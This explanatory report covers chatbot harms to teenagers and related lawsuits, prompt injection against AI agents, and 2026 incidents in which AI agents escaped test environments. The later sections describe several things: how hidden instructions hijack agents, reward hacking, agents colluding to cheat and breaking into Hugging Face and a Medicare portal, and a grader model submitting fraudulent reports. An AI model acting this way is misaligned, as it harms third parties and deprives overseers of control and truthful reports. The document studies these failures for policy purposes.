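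Such use is common among teenagers. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents on media and technology, surveyed about 1,000 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including friendship, emotional support and romantic role-play. But about 80% of the users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

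The studies suggest that the average effect on users is probably small and could be good or bad. That doesn't rule out serious harm to a few. If chatbots drove one user in 100,000 to attempt suicide, there would be a 99% chance of no such case in a trial with 1,000 participants, but about 8,000 cases among 800 million users. Trials of the usual size therefore can't settle the question the lawsuits raise. Only the companies have enough records to settle it, and outside researchers would need access to those records.

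### Why addiction and loss of skill get little research

Researchers could have studied these dangers more. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading technical AI conferences of 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two papers in the search were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability that a person hands over to a machine. The companies' own technical documents from 2022 to 2025 showed a similar gap.

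The paper offers five reasons:

- Companies deal first with harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- Reducing errors and offensive output makes a product more attractive, whereas encouraging people to use it less reduces income.
- A hateful sentence is visible on the page, while dependence develops over many conversations.
- Researchers need publications, so they choose problems where datasets and tests already exist.
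- Academics depend on the industry's models, money and computers, and tend to follow its interests.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list relies heavily on their own perception, and they don't test the reasons against one another. The second and third reasons seem the most convincing because they also fit the April 2025 update, when OpenAI measured approval but not sycophancy. The fifth is harder to accept as stated, because academics publish plenty of work that embarrasses AI companies, and one of the larger studies of emotional dependence was a joint project with OpenAI.

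The 10-in-18,000 figure probably also exaggerates the neglect. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and psychologists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere. Much of the paper's own evidence comes from those other publications, including a study of Polish doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

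In a trial of 52 programmers learning something new, those with an AI assistant understood the material less well and weren't significantly faster. But an adult who uses a calculator loses little that matters. Losing a skill is harmful if the person will need it when the machine is absent or wrong, so there is much more reason to worry about doctors than about people who write routine emails.

### What the companies changed

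Character.AI made the most drastic change. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new system for checking ages. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation.

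OpenAI kept teenagers as users and changed the product. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company added parental controls and break reminders, and began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently. OpenAI also retrained its main model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It estimates that replies that fall short of its mental health standards became 65% to 80% less common. The share of acceptable replies in a set of difficult conversations about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

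These look like real improvements, but OpenAI both set the standard and measured the results. The clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI also chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the 91% doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer.

Chalkidis and Søgaard would go further and have chatbots shut down after a set time for users who rely on them too much. They point out that companies already do this for financial reasons when free users reach a limit. A time limit could work for a teenager who chats until dawn, but it is much riskier for someone in crisis, who might lose the only conversation they are having. Alerts carry a similar risk. In August 2025, OpenAI was not reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their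 privacy, and some users would certainly stop confiding in a chatbot that did.

### State laws on companion chatbots

Since 5 November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a person. It was the first US state to do so. California followed on 1 January 2026 with similar duties and extra protection for minors, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages. Several states' chatbot safety laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). Chalkidis and Søgaard report that China has announced rules that include time limits and reminders of reality.

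The response came about two years and seven months after the Belgian report of March 2023, a far shorter lag than for a federal law on sexual deepfakes. One reason may be that Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified before the US Senate under their own names, whereas many deepfake victims had good reason to stay silent.

The New York and California laws mostly deal with users who are already in danger. Neither requires a company to test a model for sycophancy before releasing it.

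### Whether a chatbot is a product

Lawsuits could hold companies liable for how they designed their chatbots. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Chatbot companies can't easily rely on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide, because their own software writes the words. Instead, Character.AI argued that its app wasn't a product and that the First Amendment protected its output.

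In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, drawing on court records). She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Her distinction doesn't settle how to classify sycophancy. It is a design feature, because training produces it, but it reaches users only as words. The companies' argument has some force here, because American courts have generally refused to hold musicians or publishers liable for suicides that families blamed on a song or a book. Unlike a song, however, a chatbot can adapt to one user for months, and its developer can adjust it overnight when it goes wrong.

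Character.AI, Google and the families agreed in January 2026 to settle their lawsuits. Garcia's case ended permanently on 15 October without a ruling on whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. As of 25 October, Moen had found no case in which a court held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The cases against OpenAI may get further. A California judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Causation will be the hardest part to prove. In the Raine case, OpenAI points to a history of suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family in a case from October, alleges that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering.

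Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that proves deception probably won't have to prove what caused a particular death. The states also describe sycophancy as a way to increase engagement, so a court would consider OpenAI's choice of reward signals.

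Any ruling will come too late to influence how Character.AI grew. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, and that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that rehired its founders. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In December, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the winning bid for its app and business was $24.7 million, less than 1% of what Google had paid.

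The sale still needs a court's approval. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that it would include 21 million user accounts, and that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the transfer of users' data. A family with a new claim against Character.AI would have to pursue a bankrupt company or persuade a court, as Garcia tried to, that Google shares responsibility.

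## Prompt injection: a security flaw built into products after it was known

An overly agreeable chatbot can harm the person it talks to, but an AI agent with access to email might also forward that person's tax records to a thief. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it follows those instructions instead of its user's. Programmers described this flaw in public well before the big AI companies released agents that browse, read email and shop, and nobody has found a complete fix.

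### Why a model may obey a web page

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened as one long string of text, and predicts what should come next. Developers label the parts and train the model to give some of them more authority than others, but this is only a learned tendency, and it sometimes fails.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to assess whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as material to judge, but the model may treat the hidden text as an instruction.

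SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for something harmless, such as a name. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it handles everything as text to continue.

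Labels showing where text came from help less than one might expect, because models also identify its source partly by its style. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found this in research described by Simon Willison, a British programmer who keeps a running record of these attacks. When the researchers reworded malicious text to look less like the model's own reasoning, without changing its meaning, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

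### What people knew, and when

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits the company Preamble with discovering the flaw in May 2022 and reporting it to OpenAI. The public warning came that September, when another programmer, Riley Goodside, showed that a model asked to translate a sentence would instead follow instructions in the sentence. Willison named the flaw the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

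Prompt injection was mostly a joke at first. Twitter users got a bot that promoted remote work to accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, according to Vumetric's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bad bot manners* (2022). The bot could do little more than post embarrassing replies.

In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model retrieves, without ever prompting the model directly. They identified the method and the likely victims, so the warning was specific enough to act on. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on vulnerable products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub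 Copilot (Willison 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

That December, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely to ever be fully "solved".

A partial remedy is to restrict what the agent can do. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent can see private information, read material from strangers and send data out, so removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. David C recommends a related rule, that an agent reading a stranger's message should have no more access than the stranger would. But an assistant under this rule couldn't read a stranger's email and then add the meeting it proposes to a private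 calendar, which is the sort of task people want an assistant for.

### Agents that read, browse and buy

In October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and complete purchases. Its protections included a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins (Fortune, 2025). Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent, and the rival browser company Brave warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks, according to another Fortune report that December.

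OpenAI then built an automated attacker to search for weaknesses before criminals found them. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and gave it to all Atlas users.

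More agents followed in 2026. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, released an agent for office work in January. In May, Google announced Gemini Spark, which connects to a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that users connect to their messaging apps, received more than 114,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub in two months.

Researchers kept finding vulnerabilities. Willison's record for the year includes an email assistant that leaked dozens of sensitive messages when asked to summarise an inbox. The company behind it fixed the problem. The record also includes Word documents whose hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot copy those instructions into new documents. Microsoft had 144 days to work on this flaw before it became public, but still had no defence against the full class of attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent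 security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

### How often attacks succeed

To measure how easily attackers can fool AI agents, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. For example, hidden text in a marketing email might get an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

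In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. Real attackers would generally do worse, because contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for.

But an attacker who can keep trying will do much better than these rates suggest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. In a restricted coding test, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack.

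Defences have improved a lot since then. The table shows results Anthropic published in September 2026 for three of its models. The fixed attacks come from Gray Swan's competitions. The coding attacks come from a Gray Swan program that had practised on the same 40 scenarios against older Claude models. The program had 200 attempts at each.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Coding attacks: share of attempts that succeeded | Coding scenarios with at least one success |
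|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |

The coding figures include Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection, while the fixed-attack figures don't. Other developers' models did worse against the fixed attacks. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time, and most failed 24% to 53% of the time.

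A good score may not hold when the test changes. In July, The Decoder reported a score of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the fixed-attack test. By September, the test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 5's score was 4.8%. Results also depend on the type of attack. Fable 5.1 was the best of the three models against fixed attacks but much worse than Opus 5 against the coding program, so one score isn't enough to judge how safe an agent is.

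Even a tiny failure rate can matter, because an attacker can send the same email to a million people. A message that works on a model once will probably work again, so an attacker who tests messages privately until one works could do far more damage than you would expect from the average failure rate.

### Losses so far

Publicly known losses are small compared with the number of flaws. The clearest case involves Cline, a coding agent whose makers used AI to sort bug reports. A researcher warned them that someone could plant instructions in a bug report and eventually steal the keys for publishing new versions of the software. The makers didn't deal with the warning promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version, which only installed OpenClaw on users' computers.

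*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). These attempts don't show that anyone lost money, but a successful attack can go unnoticed because the agent may give its user a normal answer. The short list of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

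### The Challenger launch

Willison has predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, though he said in August that he very much hoped to be wrong. The phrase refers to the best-known study of how an organisation gets used to danger.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold would stop the rings from sealing. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

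In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA had gradually come to accept a danger, and that managers had not knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the shuttle's O-rings. When engineers found damage after an early flight in 1981, they analysed it, decided there was enough of a safety margin, and approved further flights. They did this openly, through NASA's official reviews. More damage followed, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. By 1986, they treated the damage as an acceptable risk, and anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

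Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance. It can happen even when everyone involved is competent, follows procedure and believes the system is safe. Similarly, in the near-miss experiments, people who knew that luck had averted failure became more willing to take the risk again.

### Four mechanisms, applied to AI agents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift and identifies four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. The paper covers AI development in general, but prompt injection is a good test of its argument because the flaw and the products are both public.

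Production pressure makes safety checks look like obstacles. At NASA, repeated delays gradually shifted the burden of proof onto those who urged caution. AI companies compete to release agents, and OpenAI states that it was building defences against prompt injection long before it launched Atlas, so it released the product knowing that the problem was unsolved. This is consistent with production pressure, but only internal records could show whether competition overrode anyone's objections.

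There is better public evidence of false assurance. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Rehberger warned that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans for its coding agent. In this mode, software rather than the user decides whether each action is safe. Anthropic pointed to an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4%. Later that month, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It tricked the agent into running harmful code without giving it hidden instructions, so it wasn't a classic prompt injection and the earlier test didn't cover it.

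Structural secrecy means that information does not reach the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators handled small faults with informal workarounds and seldom reported them for analysis. With AI agents, information mostly fails to pass between companies. David C finds that many experienced web security professionals misunderstand prompt injection, so a company that adds an agent to its product may not know what the model's developer knows.

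Oversight erodes when inspectors come to rely on the people they inspect. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification work for the 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI developers that write, run and enforce their own safety tests. Prompt injection fits this pattern less well, because governments and outside companies do test for it. Gray Swan has run repeated competitions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the AI company Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a large public bounty for new attacks. But developers help pay for much of this testing, and a poor score alone doesn't oblige them to change anything. Independent oversight of prompt injection is also new and weak, so it has had little opportunity to erode.

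In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues find related failures in disasters from Chernobyl to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They argue that people usually knew about the dangers beforehand but had reasons not to act. Two of their lessons apply particularly well to AI agents.

A system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports had no access to the publishing keys, but it shared stored files with a process that did.

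Organisations also give users responsibility they can't handle. OpenAI advises Atlas users to check confirmation requests carefully. In a study Anthropic published, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that at some point requested approval for a plainly dangerous command instead of a routine one. Only 13.6% refused. Auto mode, which replaces human approval with an automated check, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Dropping human approval may therefore have replaced a poor check with a better one here, even though it can look like a textbook case of normalisation.

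### Where the comparison breaks down

A practice is deviant only if it departs from a norm. NASA had written specifications for its boosters, and Kroll and colleagues note that Challenger launched at a temperature below the range the designers had planned for. AI has few such settled norms. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because practices that a mature industry would consider deviant become the standard.

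Prompt injection exploits a failure to keep untrusted data separate from commands, a precaution programmers learned long ago. Developers ignore it when they build an agent that reads strangers' emails and can also forward private ones. If no form of this separation works for language models, as those developers could reply, that was a reason to limit what agents could do. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

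The damage from prompt injection will probably unfold more like the damage from SQL injection than like the Challenger disaster. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites already depended on databases without proper protection. They became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Agents could cause a similar series of medium-sized losses without any single disaster on the scale of Challenger.

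AI developers also respond to failure differently from NASA, which kept flying with essentially the same joint. They retrain their models against new attacks, and some publish the results. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the AI field is much more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing were. They chose three cases that ended in disaster, so their evidence shows how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

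### Drifting into a risk or choosing it

Barkett and colleagues contrast normalisation with the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who breaks safety rules whenever the benefits exceed the costs. In a more charitable version of that idea, a company may honestly judge that a useful product is worth some risk, as banks do when they issue credit cards despite fraud.

OpenAI says publicly that the agent in Atlas is powerful but gives attackers more to target, and it describes being "clear-eyed about that tradeoff" as part of building responsibly. In June 2026, it released an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts the connections an attacker could use to steal data. Its head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but was worthwhile for people at higher risk. Anthropic first released its browser agent as a research preview, then strengthened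 it. When it launched the agent more widely, it was similarly open about the risk, calling the range of possible attacks "vast". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% attack success rate that remained in Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising danger, though they haven't yet carried it out. Companies revise their safety policies in public, so researchers could compare the dates and direction of the changes with other events. A company that is learning should change its rules when it gets new safety information, while one that is normalising danger should loosen them when a competitor releases something.

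A narrower version would work for prompt injection. Before release, a company could write down the highest attack rate it would accept for an agent that can read email, and a lower one for an agent that can spend money. If the company kept to those limits when a model failed, that would be good evidence of a deliberate choice. If it raised them after a failure, or gave the agent more access the week after a rival did, that would suggest drift. Other useful evidence would be how much loss the company had predicted and whether it had agreed to compensate victims.

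On present evidence, the leading developers are more likely to have knowingly accepted the risk than to have stopped noticing it. Normalisation, or plain ignorance, is a more plausible explanation for the many businesses that build on their models, such as the makers of Cline. But even when a developer accepts the risk deliberately, not everyone exposed to it has consented. A patient who emails her doctor has no say in whether an agent reads the message, and probably won't know that one did.

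## AI agents that broke out of tests: whether visible incidents bring action

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies' and governments' computers, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. Unlike prompt injection, these break-ins involved no attacker, and nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. The incidents made news around the world, so they help test the common hope that people will act on a neglected risk once a failure is visible enough.

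### The warning from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five colleagues, described a problem called reward hacking. A system trained to earn a high score may find a way to earn it without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for finding no mess might switch off its own vision.

OpenAI ran into a real case the same year when it trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat went in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. By 2025, the cheating was more sophisticated. That June, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for instance by changing the code that scored its work.

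These warnings covered how harm could come about but included little about who would suffer it. The likely victims became clearer once companies gave agents tools and let them work for hours. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that agents inside their companies would act against the companies' wishes. All four companies later admitted that their models had got into outsiders' systems.

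### What happened

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". The models had been taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

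According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's network and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators studied only one week of activity, and their agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing whether its safeguards were adequate or whether its fixes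 would work.

In most of the other cases, the developer found out weeks or months late.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer or a government made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic: three other incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
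| OpenAI: somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 21 July |

Anthropic started searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In its four incidents, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two victims it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

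Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. When it couldn't get some of the data it was looking for, it broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and took public and non-public figures. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that no personal information was involved and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive".

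The government was angrier about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

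By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Another had paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the latest case, from 6 October, a model that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, well after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

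### How the companies explain it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the causes in some detail. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, and they tried riskier things the longer they worked on it. Many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. The attack didn't improve their scores.

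Training had also encouraged this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high score. Amodei and colleagues described a very similar problem in 2016. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks such rewards may explain the Hugging Face attack, since cheating that the scoring program misses still earns a reward and becomes more likely next time.

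OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't been using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were, which Barkett and colleagues would call structural secrecy.

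In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model does things its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. It argued that Claude had reasonably believed that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that argument and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness.

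The new explanation is more convincing, partly because of a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions against real targets. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked about as often as before.

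These failures are rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which agents had attacked real organisations, about one in 23,500. A much wider search of 481 million records found no cases as serious as the four already known. But at this scale even rare failures happen repeatedly, and Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited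 ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models become more capable.

The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic also had the right to veto it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

### What a crisis can change

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that may push a known problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such an event seldom brings change by itself. Governments act when they see a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the people in power want to adopt it. A crisis draws attention to the problem, but that attention soon fades, and there may not be enough time to develop a policy from scratch.

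Thomas Birkland tested the idea on natural disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Earthquakes led to more serious policy debate than hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers had already organised around earthquakes and had measures to propose.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a good example of a focusing event that led to action. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months later, in August 1990.

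The agent incidents were weaker focusing events than that. There were no pictures of dying seabirds, and most victims didn't know they were victims. Under Birkland's definition, the public and policymakers learn about a focusing event at almost the same time, which makes it hard for anyone to manage the story. The developers usually knew about the agent incidents first. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least six weeks before the public did. Hugging Face is an important exception, because it detected the intruder in its own systems and announced it.

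### Promises, voluntary steps and binding duties

The companies and governments responded in several ways, and only some of these oblige a company to do anything.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| US government's agreement with AI companies | Signed in late September | Promise |
| OpenAI's published list of incidents | 19 cases by mid-October | Voluntary step |
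| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced in October and November | Voluntary step |
| Alabama's investigation of OpenAI | Subpoena issued in August | Binding, but only a demand for information |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | None is law | Binding if passed |
| Australian AI safety law | The government may introduce it in 2027 | Binding if passed |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since 2 August, under a 2024 law | Binding |

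The companies acted first. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of trouble. OpenAI paused part of its training, delayed a new model and began requiring the monitoring it had left off. OpenAI staff who receive a severe alert must now normally stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These changes address the causes of the July breach, and they delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so they deserve more credit than a statement of principles, although OpenAI can relax them whenever it likes.

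Disclosure of these incidents has also been largely voluntary. In September, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and publishing them, as ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events. California's law, for example, generally requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured.

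Outside evaluators are a more promising check. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. They can publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

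Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Still, evaluators without legal power can find things out, and METR has published criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed. The arrangement is better at producing information than at stopping a company from doing something dangerous.

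The US government has asked very little of AI companies. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that the agreement he signed in late September lists voluntary steps and largely lets the companies police themselves.

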